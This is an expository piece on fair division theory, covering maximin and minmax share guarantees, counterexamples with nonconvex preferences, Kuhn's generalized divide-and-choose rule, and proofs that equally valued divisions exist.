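The uniform rule always leaves everyone at least as well off as an equal split would. Since nobody gets more than the cap, the cap must be at least an equal share of the total. Each person therefore gets either her ideal amount or an amount between the equal split and her ideal. The same reasoning works in reverse for a common minimum. Cutting everyone's ideal by the same proportion can leave someone worse off than an equal split would. If the ideals are six and five hours, the second colleague gets about 4.5 hours, although an equal split would have given her exactly the five she wants.

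*Welfare bounds in the fair division problem* (1992) considers how far above this floor a person can rise under rules that are efficient, treat people alike and do not depend on how we name or measure the goods. Suppose we fix the amount of each good per person, but let the number of people and the others' tastes vary. Under any such rule, a person's worst outcome is no better than her equal split. Her best outcome is at least as good as what she could get by trading her equal split at prices that give the total amount of each good the same value. For Farid, a kilo of flour and a litre of milk then cost the same, and the best he can buy is 8 kilos and 4 litres, worth 256 to him. There is a rule that attains both bounds, and under it Farid never gets less than 216 or more than 256, whoever he shares with.

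## What goes wrong when preferences are neither additive nor convex?

When preferences are additive or convex, an average share is enough to give everyone the maximin level. People who prefer extremes to averages would rather divide the stock unequally, and a division that suits one of them may leave nothing suitable for anyone else.

### Two people and one commodity

Ann and Bob must divide exactly ten hours between them. Ann values x hours at x(12 − x), and Bob values them at x(x − 6). Ann's maximin level is 35, which she gets from an equal split. Bob's is 0, which he gets by putting all ten hours in one share and none in the other. No division gives both of them their maximin level, because Ann needs between five and seven hours to reach 35, and Bob values the remaining three to five hours below 0.

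Bob reaches his maximin level of 0 only if he gets no hours or at least six. Ann then gets either ten hours, worth 20 to her, or at most four, worth at most 32. Either way, she falls short of her maximin level of 35, so Bogomolnaia and Moulin conclude that no division gives both of them their maximin levels. Likewise, Ann reaches 35 only if she gets between five and seven hours, which leaves Bob between three and five, worth at most −5 to him.

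The maximin level therefore cannot be guaranteed to everyone on the general domain, even with two people and a single commodity. Ann's preferences are convex, so one person with nonconvex preferences is enough to cause the failure. The failure also depends on Ann wanting a moderate amount. If she wanted as many hours as possible, or as few as possible, one of them could take all ten and both would have at least their maximin levels. The example also depends on the rule that nobody may throw anything away. Otherwise Bob could take no hours and Ann could take her ideal six.

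### When more is always better

If there is only one commodity and everyone prefers more of it to less, their preferences are convex and the equal split gives them all the maximin level. A counterexample with monotone utility therefore needs at least two goods, and two are enough.

Suppose Hana and Ivo share a litre of white paint and a litre of blue paint. Hana mixes equal amounts of the two to make light blue, so x litres of white and y litres of blue are worth min{x, y} to her. Ivo wants to paint a wall either white or blue and doesn't mind which, so the same bundle is worth max{x, y} to him. Her utility is called Leontief and his is called anti-Leontief.

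Hana would put half a litre of each colour in both parts, so her maximin level is 1/2. Ivo would put all the white in one part and all the blue in the other. Either part is worth 1 to him, and this is his maximin level. If Hana gets x and y, Ivo gets 1 − x and 1 − y, and the larger of his two amounts is

max{1 − x, 1 − y} = 1 − min{x, y}.

Hana's and Ivo's utilities add up to 1 in every division, but their maximin levels add up to 3/2, so no division gives both of them their maximin level. If Hana has half a litre of each colour, Ivo's utility is 1/2. If Ivo has a full litre of one colour, Hana has none of that colour and her utility is 0.

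So it doesn't help to assume that everyone likes every part of the stock, or that only the amounts of a few uniform commodities matter. Ivo's preferences are separable and monotone but not convex, because he likes half a litre of each colour less than a full litre of either.

The minmax levels are 0 for Hana and 1/2 for Ivo, which add up to only 1/2. This leaves room for a compromise, such as 1/4 for Hana and 3/4 for Ivo, that gives each of them more than their minmax level and less than their maximin level. This raises the question of whether some guarantee could always give people more than their minmax level.

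### One person's best outcome and everyone else's worst

Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example in which the conflict is as severe as possible. Three people, A, B and C, share nine goods, with one unit of each. Each person divides the goods into three triples in a different way.

| Person | First triple | Second triple | Third triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| B | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |
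| C | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |

A triple is worth the smallest of the three amounts a person has of its goods, and her utility is the value of her best triple. If z₁, …, z₉ are the amounts she gets, A's utility is

u(z) = max{min(z₁, z₂, z₃), min(z₄, z₅, z₆), min(z₇, z₈, z₉)}.

(The authors' online copy of the paper has good 5 in place of good 8 in C's first triple. This must be a misprint, because C would then have no use for good 8.)

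Any triple of one person shares exactly one good with any triple of another. We can check this by writing the goods in a square with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9. A's triples are the rows. B's triples are the diagonals running down to the right (1, 5, 9; 2, 6, 7; 3, 4, 8), and C's are the diagonals running down to the left (1, 6, 8; 2, 4, 9; 3, 5, 7), wrapping around at the edges. Each diagonal has one good in each row, so it shares exactly one good with each of A's triples. Comparing the two lists shows that each of B's triples also shares exactly one good with each of C's.

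Each person can make three shares worth 1 to her by putting one of her triples in each. Even the whole stock is worth only 1 to her, so her maximin level is 1. If the shares are someone else's triples, each contains only one good from each of her own triples, so all three are worth 0 to her. Her minmax level is therefore 0, the lowest utility she can have.

If A reaches her maximin level, she has every good in one of her triples. That triple contains a good from each of B's and C's triples, so neither of them has a complete triple and both have utility 0. The same happens to the other two if B or C reaches the maximin level. A rule that guarantees the maximin level to one of these three people therefore can't guarantee more than the minmax level to either of the others.

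Under additive utility, differences in taste make it possible for everyone to get more than a proportional share. In this example they are harmful. Three people with A's tastes could each take one row and have utility 1.

The three can still compromise. A could aim for goods 1, 2, 3, B for 1, 5, 9 and C for 3, 5, 7. Each pair then competes for only one good, and if each pair splits that good equally, all three have utility 1/2. They can't all do better, because any two people's utilities add up to at most 1.

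Bogomolnaia and Moulin extend the example to any number of people n. Each pair of people has its own square of n² goods, in which one of them wants a complete row and the other a complete column. A person's utility is the lowest she achieves in any of her n − 1 squares. Anyone who reaches the maximin level has a complete row or column in each of her squares, which prevents everyone else from completing theirs in the square they share with her, so they all end up with 0. With four people, the example needs six squares of sixteen goods each.

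### No room for compromise

In a preprint of the same paper, Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example with two people and two goods in which even a compromise is impossible. We can think of the goods as all the stock of two companies, where a stake above one half gives control. Jonas wants to control both companies or neither, while Kira wants to control exactly one.

Suppose a person gets fractions x and y of the two companies. If x and y are on the same side of 1/2, Jonas's utility is twice the distance from 1/2 to whichever stake is closer to it. Otherwise, his utility is 0. Kira's utility is the same distance if x and y are on opposite sides of 1/2, and 0 if they are not. Both utilities change continuously and lie between 0 and 1. (The general model assigns 0 to the empty share, which Jonas values at 1. Subtracting 1 from all his utilities fixes this and leaves his ranking unchanged.)

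| | Maximin level | Division that yields it | Minmax level | Division that yields it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 1 | Both companies, nothing | 0 | One company each |
| Kira | 1 | One company each | 0 | Both companies, nothing |

If Jonas controls both companies or neither, Kira controls neither or both, so her utility is 0. If he controls exactly one, she controls the other, so his utility is 0. If they split a company equally, both have utility 0. So every division leaves at least one of them at the minmax level. Divide and choose can give the divider 1, but the chooser then gets 0.

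Jonas has an unusual taste, since he likes everything and nothing equally well, but the problem remains when more is always better. Suppose there are four companies, a bakery and a brewery in the north and a bakery and a brewery in the south. Lena wants to control both companies in one region, and Milan wants to control both companies in one trade. Let s be the smaller of Lena's stakes in a region's two companies. The region is worth 2s − 1 to her if s is above 1/2 and nothing otherwise, and her utility is the value of her better region. Milan's utility is the same with trades in place of regions.

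Lena can divide the stock into north and south, and each part is worth 1 to her. If she divides it into bakeries and breweries, each part is worth 0. Her maximin level is therefore 1 and her minmax level is 0, and Milan's levels are the same. If Lena's utility is above 0, she controls both companies in some region, and so a bakery and a brewery. Milan then cannot control both bakeries or both breweries, so his utility is 0.

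If Γ is any guarantee for two people on a domain that includes Lena's and Milan's utilities, some division must give both of them at least their guaranteed levels. In every division at least one of them has utility 0, so one of them is guaranteed at most 0, the minmax level. Thus, in both the general and the monotone domain, no guarantee raises everyone above the minmax level at every profile, although everyone can always have the minmax level itself. A guarantee could be 1 for people with Lena's utility and 0 for people with Milan's, or the reverse.

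The same argument works for tasks. Suppose the four companies are four tasks. Lena wants someone else to do more than half of both tasks in one region, and Milan wants someone else to do more than half of both tasks in one trade. With only two people, Milan must do whatever Lena avoids, so again only one of them can succeed.

We can change the nine-good example with three people so that a triple counts only if a person has more than half of each of its goods. Any two triples belonging to different people share a good, and two people can't both have more than half of it, so at most one of the three can have more than the minmax level. If we change the larger example in the same way, at most one of the n people can have more than the minmax level.

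### Fractions of the maximin level

In the monotone domain, we cannot guarantee everyone even a small fixed fraction of the maximin level, because either Lena or Milan always ends up with utility 0. For indivisible goods and additive utility, a large literature studies such guarantees, with fractions such as three quarters.

Even when both people can have something, a fraction of the maximin level means little if utility only ranks shares. To get two thirds of their maximin levels, Hana needs 1/3 and Ivo needs 2/3, which add up to exactly 1, so this is just feasible. But squaring their utilities, or taking the square roots, changes the amounts of paint they need for two thirds of the maximin level, even though their rankings stay the same.

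| Numbers used for utility | Litres of each colour Hana needs | Litres of one colour Ivo needs | Total needed of that colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Original | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Squares | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

If we take square roots of the utilities, a third of a litre is left over. If we square them, there isn't enough paint, and higher powers require still more. With twelfth powers, even one percent of the maximin level requires 0.34 litres for Hana and 0.68 for Ivo, slightly more than there is. A monotone domain contains all these versions of their utilities, so a guarantee of any fixed fraction would have to hold for all of them. But for any such fraction, a high enough power brings the amounts of paint required as close as we like to the maximin shares themselves.

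Under general utility functions, the maximin level may also be zero or negative, which complicates promising people only a fraction of it. Bob's level is 0, so three quarters of it is also 0, and he still needs either no hours or at least six. When the level is negative, as it can be with tasks, a fraction of it is a better outcome than the level itself, so a weaker promise has to multiply it by more than one.

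Additive utility gives these ratios more meaning, since doubling all of a person's values doubles her maximin level. But Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi (2021) point out in *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* that whether a bundle reaches a given fraction of the maximin share can still depend on irrelevant details. Suppose three people share four indivisible goods, which Alice values at 30, 39, 40 and 41. Her best division pairs the first two, so her maximin share is 40. The good worth 30 gives her exactly three quarters of that. If she valued the third good at slightly more than 40, the good worth 30 would no longer be enough, although her ranking of all the bundles would be the same.

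*Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Chores* (2022) has a similar example with four people and four chores, which one of them values at −1, −5, −7 and −9. Her maximin share is −9, and four thirds of it is −12, so a rule with that limit may give her the second and third chores. If the fourth chore becomes slightly less unpleasant, the limit moves closer to zero and these two chores exceed it, even though she doesn't have to do the fourth.

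Budish suggested a weaker level that depends only on rankings, and Hosseini and colleagues develop the idea. A person imagines dividing the stock into more shares than there are people, and her level is the value of the worst share. If Alice makes four shares instead of three, the worst is the good worth 30, and slight changes in the value of the other goods don't change her level.

In the monotone domain, however, this level can be infeasible no matter how many shares people imagine. Suppose there are 100 regions and 100 trades, with one company for each combination. Lena now wants to control every company in one region, and Milan every company in one trade. Each could divide the stock into 100 shares and value every share at 1. But any region and any trade have one company in common, which Lena and Milan can't both control, so at least one of them still ends up with 0.

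## What can be promised to people whose preferences are only continuous?

Even where no rule can promise everyone the maximin level, some rule can promise everyone the minmax level. A person's minmax level is the value to her of the best share in the division that is worst for her. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that this guarantee is possible in the general domain, for any stock and any number of people.

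The rule they use dates from 1967, when Harold Kuhn extended Steinhaus's three-person version of divide and choose to any number. Few people have studied it since, though Van Essen and Wooders (2026), in *Divide-and-Choose Games and the Shapley Value*, adapt it to a single indivisible item whose new owner compensates the others in cash.

### Kuhn's rule

The people stand in a fixed order, and the rule proceeds in rounds.

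1. The first person in the order cuts the stock into as many shares as there are people.
2. Everyone else names the shares she would accept. The divider has to accept all of them.
3. As many people as possible receive a share they accept and leave, on condition that nobody who stays behind accepts any of the shares that go.
4. Those who stay put the remaining shares back together and start again, with the first of them in the order as the new divider. If only one person stays, she takes what is left.

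With three people, if each of the two non-dividers accepts at least one share, there may be a way to give each of them a different share they accept, and the divider then takes the third. Otherwise, both accept only the same share. The divider then takes one of the other two, and the non-dividers split the rest by divide and choose.

The condition in the third step needs more care with four or more people. Suppose Olga has cut a stock into shares A, B, C and D, and the others respond as follows.

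| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga (divider) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Pavel | accepts | | | |
| Rosa | accepts | | | |
| Sam | accepts | accepts | | |

Pavel and Rosa both want A, so Kuhn's rule gives it to neither of them yet. Sam leaves with B and Olga with C or D, and Pavel and Rosa divide A and the remaining share between them. If Sam took A instead, Pavel and Rosa would have to divide shares that neither of them accepts. If Pavel took A, Rosa would be left with shares she doesn't accept.

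We can always find a group of people who may leave. First, hand out accepted shares to as many people as possible, ignoring the condition about those who stay behind. If everyone has a share, we are done. Otherwise, start a waiting group with the people who have none. Every share that one of them accepts already has a holder, since otherwise we could have given one more person a share. Add these holders to the waiting group. Every share they accept must also have a holder, because otherwise we could pass shares along and give one more person a share. Add those holders too, and continue until the group stops growing.

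Nobody in the waiting group now accepts a share held by someone outside it, so the people outside can leave with their shares. The divider is always one of them. Every share that a member of the group accepts is held by a member, and at least one member has no share, so the members outnumber the shares they accept. The divider accepts all n shares, so a group that included the divider would need more than n members, but there are only n people. Hence at least one person leaves in every round, and n people need at most n − 1 rounds of cutting.

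In the table, we might first give A to Pavel, B to Sam and C to Olga. Rosa starts the waiting group. She accepts only A, so Pavel joins her. He also accepts only A, so no one else joins.

*Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi, 2019) studies this step as a separate problem. It proves that the largest group that may leave is always the same, however we first hand out the shares. There may still be a choice of shares, as there is for Olga between C and D. The paper also shows why it matters that the divider accepts every share. If two people both like only the same house, neither can take it without leaving the other envious.

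### A safe strategy

We call a person's minmax level in the original problem, with the whole stock and all n people, m. When someone else divides, her safe strategy is to accept a share exactly when it is worth at least m to her. When she divides, she cuts the remaining stock into shares that are all equally good for her.

Suppose that k people have already left and she is still waiting. She accepted none of the k shares they took, so each of those shares is worth less than m to her. The next divider cuts the rest into n − k new shares, which together with the old ones divide the whole stock into n shares. By the definition of the minmax level, the best share in any such division is worth at least m to her. The old shares are worth less than that, so the best share is a new one, and she always has a share to accept. If she is the divider, the new shares all have the same value to her, so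 each is worth at least m. If she is the last person waiting, the one new share is everything that remains, and the same reasoning applies.

This proof makes no assumption about how the others behave, and since everyone has such a strategy, the minmax level is a guarantee.

The proof relies on two properties of the level m. A person can cut the whole stock into n shares that she accepts, and after others take any k shares that she does not accept, she can cut the rest into n − k shares that she accepts. For additive utility, Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi state these as general conditions under which Kuhn's rule can meet a person's target. The maximin level meets the first condition but may fail the second. With three people and ten hours, for example, Bob's maximin level is 0. Five hours are worth −5 to him, so he would refuse them if his target were 0. But if somebody else took five hours,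 he could not cut the other five into two shares each worth at least 0 to him.

Like divide and choose, Kuhn's rule requires little information from the participants. In a group of ten, nobody has to judge more than 54 shares. Bogomolnaia and Moulin point out that nobody has to say which parts of the stock she considers good or bad, which helps anyone who wants to keep her opinion of particular chores private. Unlike the last diminisher, the rule also works when the stock contains both good and bad parts.

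### Three people and ten hours

Suppose Ann and Bob share their ten hours with Nora. As before, x hours are worth x(12 − x) to Ann and x(x − 6) to Bob. They are worth x to Nora.

| | Minmax level | Maximin level | Shares acceptable under the safe strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 28.9 | 2 to 10 hours |
| Bob | −8.9 | 0 | At most 2⅔ hours, or at least 3⅓ |
| Nora | 3.3 | 3.3 | At least 3⅓ hours |

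Bob likes three hours least, and shares close to three hours are almost as bad. The worst division for him is the equal split, where each share is worth 3⅓ × (3⅓ − 6), or about −8.9. Any other division has at least one share longer than 3⅓ hours, which is worth more to him.

If Ann cuts first, she can make three equally good shares only by putting 3⅓ hours in each. Bob and Nora accept all of them, and the rule ends after one round. Ann and Nora reach their maximin levels, and Bob gets exactly his minmax level. The same happens if Nora cuts first.

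If Bob cuts first, he can also make equally good shares by dividing the time into 2, 4 and 4 hours, since he values two hours at 2 × (−4) = −8 and four hours at 4 × (−2) = −8. Ann accepts all three shares and Nora accepts the two longer ones, so Nora gets four hours, and Ann and Bob get the other two shares. The rule doesn't determine which of them gets two hours and which gets four, but the choice matters only to Ann, who values two hours at 20 and four hours at 32.

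But Bob can do better still by cutting shares of 0, 0 and 10 hours. He values them at 0, 0 and 40, so his worst share is worth 0, which is his maximin level. Ann and Nora both accept only the ten hours, so Bob leaves with no hours. Ann then cuts the ten hours into five and five, Nora accepts both shares, and each takes one.

| First division | Ann | Bob | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or Nora cuts 3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓ | 28.9 | −8.9 | 3.3 |
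| Bob cuts 2, 4, 4 | 20 or 32 | −8 | 4 |
| Bob cuts 0, 0, 10 | 35 | 0 | 5 |

All three people are better off in the last row than in the first, so their order can matter a lot even if everyone plays safe.

### The first divider's advantage

The first divider always leaves in the first round with one of the shares she cut, so she can secure her maximin level by cutting the division whose worst share is best for her, as Bob does with 0, 0 and 10. The shares in this division need not be equally good. But if more is always better for her, she can trim the better shares and add the trimmings to the worst one until all are equally good. This makes the worst share no worse, so a division into equally good shares also secures her the maximin level, or a level as close to it as she likes.

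Nobody else can secure more than her minmax level. Suppose the first divider cuts the division that is worst for Bob, and everyone except Bob accepts every share. If Bob accepts at least one share, everyone can get a share they accept at once. If he refuses them all, the others each take a share and he gets the one that remains. Either way, his share comes from his worst division, where the best share is worth exactly his minmax level to him. The others need not intend to harm him. Ann follows her own safe strategy when she cuts three equal shares, and so does Nora when she accepts them all.

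People who divide in a later round can secure the maximin level of the stock that is left, but this may be lower than their original maximin level. Suppose Ivo and three others share a litre of white paint and a litre of blue, and Ivo values a share at the larger of its two amounts. If he divided first, he could put half a litre of one colour in each share, so his maximin level is 1/2. His minmax level is 1/4, the value of an equal split. Now suppose someone else divides first and cuts three shares with 0.24 litres of each colour and one with 0.28 litres of each. Ivo accepts only the last share. If the other two also accept only that share, the divider leaves with a smaller one, and the remaining three people have 0.76 litres of each colour. If Ivo divides next, his best division halves one colour and leaves the other whole, which secures him only 0.38.

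With additive utility, the first divider has no better guarantee than anyone else. If she plays safe, she gets exactly her proportional share, while the others may get more, so people may prefer not to go first. Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi note that people might quarrel over who has to cut, and that drawing lots would settle it. Other rules avoid the problem by giving nobody a special role.

### Equally good shares when nothing is worse than nothing

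The safe strategy assumes that a divider can cut any remaining stock into equally good shares. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call such a division an equipartition. We still need to show that one exists for every continuous utility function and every number of shares.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin first reduce the problem to cutting a line segment. They choose a point in the stock and grow a ball around it from time 0 until it contains everything at time 1. The part of the stock that the ball reaches between times a and b is a shell, whose value we call f(a, b). This value changes continuously with a and b, and it is zero when a = b because the shell is then empty. If we can cut the segment from 0 to 1 into n pieces with equal values of f, the corresponding shells are n equally good shares.

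This is fairly easy if no share is worse than an empty one. If we cut the segment into three pieces, their lengths add up to 1, so we can represent every way of cutting it by a point in a triangle, with one corner for each piece. At its corner, a piece is the whole segment, and on the opposite side it is empty. We colour each point red if the first piece is the worst, blue if the second is, and green if the third is. Points where pieces tie for worst get more than one colour.

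Along the side where the first piece is empty, that piece is worth zero and no piece is worth less, so the entire side is red. Likewise, one of the other sides is entirely blue and the third entirely green. A lemma that Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz published in 1929 implies that three such coloured regions, which together cover the triangle and include their borders, have a point in common. At that point, all three pieces are tied for worst, so they have the same value. The argument works for any number of pieces if we replace the triangle with its higher-dimensional equivalent. If an empty share is at least as good as any other, as with chores, we colour each point by the best piece instead.

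Lopez and Reisner (2007), in *A note on curves equipartition*, prove the easy case in another way while studying how to place points along a curve so that neighbouring points are equally far apart. They use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves some point unmoved. Their proof also shows that, unless the segment has a division in which every piece is worthless, we can cut it so that the values of the pieces are in any proportions we like, such as 3 to 2 to 1. *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning* (2025) also uses Brouwer's theorem, for a cake that people value differently. If nobody's utility is ever negative and all the utilities are on the same scale, then for any left-to-right order of the people, we can give them adjacent pieces so that each person values her own piece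 equally.

### When parts of the stock are good and parts are bad

The colouring argument fails when the assets and debts of a partnership are divided. An empty piece is worth zero, but another piece may consist mostly of debts and be worth −5. The first piece may therefore be the best of the three on the side of the triangle where it is empty, so that side need not be red. Colouring by the best piece doesn't help either, since another piece may consist mostly of assets and be worth more than the empty one.

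We also can't find the division by cutting off one share at a time, as we can with additive utility. Without additivity, we don't know the common value until we have found the division, and we can infer little about the value of the rest from the value of a slice.

Avvakumov and Karasev (2020), in *Equipartition of a Segment*, prove that an equipartition still exists even if the function f is positive for some pieces and negative for others, as long as f is continuous and equals zero for empty pieces. Their proof starts with a prime number of pieces and counts solutions.

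Suppose first that the value of a piece is its length. Then there is only one way to cut the segment into p equally good pieces, and there are p! ways to label those pieces with the numbers 1 to p. These labellings fall into (p − 1)! groups of p. Labellings in the same group differ only by rotating the labels, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, and so on until p becomes 1. With three pieces, there are six labellings in two groups.

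As the value function changes gradually from length to f, solutions may move, appear or disappear. Avvakumov and Karasev show that the number of groups, each counted with a suitable plus or minus sign, can change only by multiples of p. With three pieces, the count starts at 2 and changes by multiples of 3, so it can never reach zero and a solution always exists. The same holds for every prime p, because the count starts at (p − 1)!, which is never a multiple of p. For two pieces, this is the sweeping-knife argument. Mathematicians call such results Borsuk–Ulam theorems, after a classic theorem about continuous functions on a sphere.

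The count does not settle the case of six pieces, because 5! = 120 is a multiple of 6 and could fall to zero in steps of 6. One could instead look for a way to cut the segment into two parts, and each part into three equally good pieces, so that all six pieces have the same value. This is difficult because the common value of a part's three pieces may depend on how the part is cut.

If Bob has fewer than six hours to cut into three equally good shares, for example, he can only split them equally. With exactly six hours, he can choose 2, 2 and 2, worth −8 each, or 0, 0 and 6, worth 0 each. With ten hours, the shares can be worth either −8.9 or −8 each. If we always picked the highest value, it would jump from about −8 to 0 as the total reached six hours, so we could not treat it as a continuous function in the next step. Always picking the equal split would avoid the jump for Bob, but other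 preferences may allow no such continuous choice.

Avvakumov and Karasev therefore keep all the possible values. In a diagram with the possible parts of the segment along the bottom and values up the side, we mark above each part every value that its three pieces can have in common. The marked points need not form the graph of a function, but they always form a barrier that no continuous path from the bottom of the diagram to the top can avoid crossing. This is enough for the counting argument to work for the next prime factor, and the new marked points again form a barrier. After the last factor, the vertical path above the whole segment must cross a marked point, so we can cut the segment into n equally good pieces.

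Several cases of the theorem were already known. The 1929 lemma covers functions that are never negative, additive functions are an easy exercise, and earlier work covered functions of either sign when the number of pieces is a power of a prime, such as 2, 3, 4 or 5. The smallest new case is six pieces, so Kuhn's rule needs only the older results for groups of up to five people. Seven is prime, but a group of seven needs the new theorem if one person leaves in the first round, because six remain.

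The theorem gives pieces without gaps, but Kuhn's rule doesn't guarantee everyone such a piece. Suppose seven people divide a strip of land along a road, and the first divider cuts it into seven adjacent plots. If she leaves with a plot in the middle, the others have two separate stretches to divide. The next divider can still cut them into equally good shares, but one share may include land on both sides of the gap.

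## How far can the domains that allow the maximin level be extended?

The maximin level can be guaranteed to everyone in a group if they all have additive utility, or if they all have convex preferences over a few uniform commodities. But a group may include both kinds of people. One heir may value every spot of an estate differently, while another wants meadow and woodland in equal amounts. A single domain that allows the maximin level covers both heirs.

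### A domain that contains both

A measure is a quantity that adds up over the parts of a share, such as area or market price. Mathematically, it is the same kind of object as an additive utility, with a bounded density that may be negative in places. Suppose a person cares about a share S only through finitely many measures μ₁, …, μ_K, so that

u(S) = F(μ₁(S), …, μ_K(S)).

The function F must be continuous, and the preferences it represents over lists of amounts must be convex. Each person may have her own measures and her own F. We call the set of all such utilities the joint domain.

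This domain includes anyone with additive utility, whose only measure is her own value, and anyone with convex preferences over commodities, whose measures are the amounts of flour, milk and so on.

Everyone in this domain can have the maximin level. LiCalzi and Nicolò (2005), in *Efficient Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations over a Single Good*, restate a result of Dubins and Spanier from 1961. Given finitely many measures and any proportions that add up to one, some division gives its shares exactly those proportions of every measure. We get it by applying Lyapunov's theorem to all the measures together and taking off one share at a time. (The result is stated for positive measures, but we can list the positive and negative parts of a density separately.)

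Now put the measures of all n people on one list and divide the stock so that each share contains exactly one n-th of every measure. Each person then gets

F(μ₁(stock)/n, …, μ_K(stock)/n).

This is her maximin level, by the same averaging argument as for the equal split, applied to her measures instead of the amounts of each commodity. So everyone gets their maximin level at the same time.

Suppose Tara and Umar inherit a strip of land 12 kilometres long, with meadow in the western half and woodland in the eastern half. Tara's utility is additive. Her value per kilometre rises steadily from 0 at the western end to 12 at the eastern end, so the whole strip is worth 72 to her. Umar's utility is the smaller of the lengths of meadow and woodland he receives. Tara's maximin level is 36 and Umar's is 3.

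The three measures on the list are Tara's value, the length of meadow and the length of woodland. If one share consists of the middle 3 kilometres of the meadow and the middle 3 kilometres of the woodland, that share and the rest each contain half of every measure, so Tara and Umar can each take either share. Splitting the meadow and the woodland equally is not enough by itself. If Umar took the eastern 3 kilometres of each, his utility would still be 3, but Tara's share would be worth only 27 to her.

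Like an equal split, the exact division only sets a minimum, which other divisions can improve on. For example, if Umar takes the western 3.5 kilometres of the meadow and of the woodland, his utility is 3.5 and Tara's is 38.75.

The list of measures has to be finite. Suppose someone counted the land west of each point on the strip as a separate measure. A share with exactly half of each measure would have to contain half of almost every spot, which is impossible, though a share made of thin enough strips can come as close as we like.

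Convexity excludes people who prefer concentrated holdings. Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni assume the opposite, that someone who likes two holdings equally well likes either of them at least as much as half of each combined. The landowner who can choose between grazing and holiday cottages has such preferences. To her, the eastern and western halves of her land are worth 0.8 and 0.2 under the first plan, and 0.3 and 0.7 under the second. If each half is uniform, she can make one share from ten elevenths of the eastern half and the other from the rest of the land, and each share is worth 8/11, or about 0.73, under its better plan. An exact half of everything is worth 0.5 to her, and Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni's theorem guarantees her only that much.

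If she shares the land with someone who wants equal amounts of east and west, he needs half of each to reach his maximin level. That leaves her half of each, which is worth 0.5 to her. This is below her maximin level, so her utility function can't be added to the joint domain.

### What can join the convex preferences

The landowner's case is an instance of a general rule. Suppose the stock is a bundle ω of commodities, n people share it, and all convex preferences are allowed. Let v be any other continuous utility over bundles. Then v can be added only if the equal split is as good for this newcomer as the worst share in her best division, that is, if

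v(ω/n) = Maxmin(v; n).

To prove this, suppose the newcomer is in a group with n − 1 people who want exactly one n-th of every commodity and like a bundle less the further it is from that ideal. These preferences are convex, and only the ideal bundle gives these people their maximin level. If they all get it, exactly ω/n is left for the newcomer, so v(ω/n) must be at least Maxmin(v; n) for her to get her maximin level too. It can't be higher, because the equal split is one of the divisions she could make.

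If everyone prefers more to less, we can't use people with such an ideal, but we can use people with Leontief preferences. Each of them needs at least one n-th of every commodity, so n − 1 of them leave the newcomer at most one n-th of each, which is no better for her than the equal split. For tasks, we can use people who mind only the task of which they do the largest fraction.

The condition is also sufficient. Everyone who meets it, including everyone with convex preferences, gets their maximin level from an equal split, whatever the others' preferences are. So for that stock and number of people, the utilities that meet the condition form the largest domain that includes all convex preferences and allows everyone to be guaranteed the maximin level.

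The same boundary applies to the joint domain if the newcomer's utility depends on finitely many measures. Suppose we divide among her and n − 1 people who each want exactly one n-th of each of these measures. Satisfying them leaves her exactly one n-th of each measure too, so she can join the domain only if that share gives her the maximin level.

Some people without convex preferences meet the condition. Suppose Vera shares one unit of flour and one unit of milk with others. She can bake pancakes, which take equal amounts of both, or sell all her flour and pay half a unit's worth in fees. With x units of flour and y units of milk, her utility is

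u(x, y) = max{min{x, y}, x − 1/2}.

Vera values the bundles (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0) at 0.4 each, but their even mixture, (0.65, 0.2), at only 0.2, so her preferences aren't convex. Still, her utility is never greater than x, the amount of flour she has. In any division into n shares, some share has at most 1/n of the flour, so the worst share is worth at most 1/n to her. The equal split gives her that much. Vera can therefore join people with convex preferences in a group of any size.

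Other utilities can be added to the domain only for some group sizes. Ivo wants to paint a wall either white or blue, and half a litre of either colour is enough. He has a litre of each colour to share. With two people, the equal split gives him half a litre of each, which is enough for his wall. With three people, the equal split gives him only a third of a litre of each. But he could divide the paint into one share with all the white and two shares with half a litre of blue each, and any of these would be enough for his wall. Suppose he shares the paint with two people like Hana, who mixes equal amounts of white and blue. Each of them needs a third of a litre of each colour to reach their maximin level. That leaves Ivo a third of a litre of each, a sixth of a litre less than he needs of either colour.

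### People who can share with anyone

People with additive utility are easier to accommodate than people with convex preferences. Suppose there are two people, one with any continuous utility and the other with additive utility. If the first divides and the second chooses, the first can secure her maximin level, and the second gets at least half of his utility for the whole, and that half is his maximin level.

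For larger groups, we can use Kuhn's rule. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that the first divider can secure her maximin level and everyone else the minmax level. For people with additive utility, these are the same, so one person with any continuous utility can join n − 1 people with additive utility, and all of them can have the maximin level. (In the general model she may only be able to come as close to it as she likes.)

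The same method works if several people share the unusual utility. One of them makes the first division, and the others with that utility accept every share in it. Under Kuhn's rule, anyone who accepts every share leaves at once, for the same reason the divider does. Everyone with the unusual utility therefore leaves in the first round with a share from her own maximin division, and the people with additive utility divide the rest. For example, suppose two people with Bob's preferences share ten hours with Nora, who wants as many as possible. One of the two proposes shares of zero, zero and ten hours. Nora takes the ten, and the other two get none, which gives them their maximin level.

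These arguments use only one fact about additive utility, that the minmax and maximin levels coincide. The levels can also coincide for utilities that are neither additive nor convex. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that when more is always better, the two levels are the lowest and highest values that a division into equally good shares can have, so they coincide if all such divisions have the same value.

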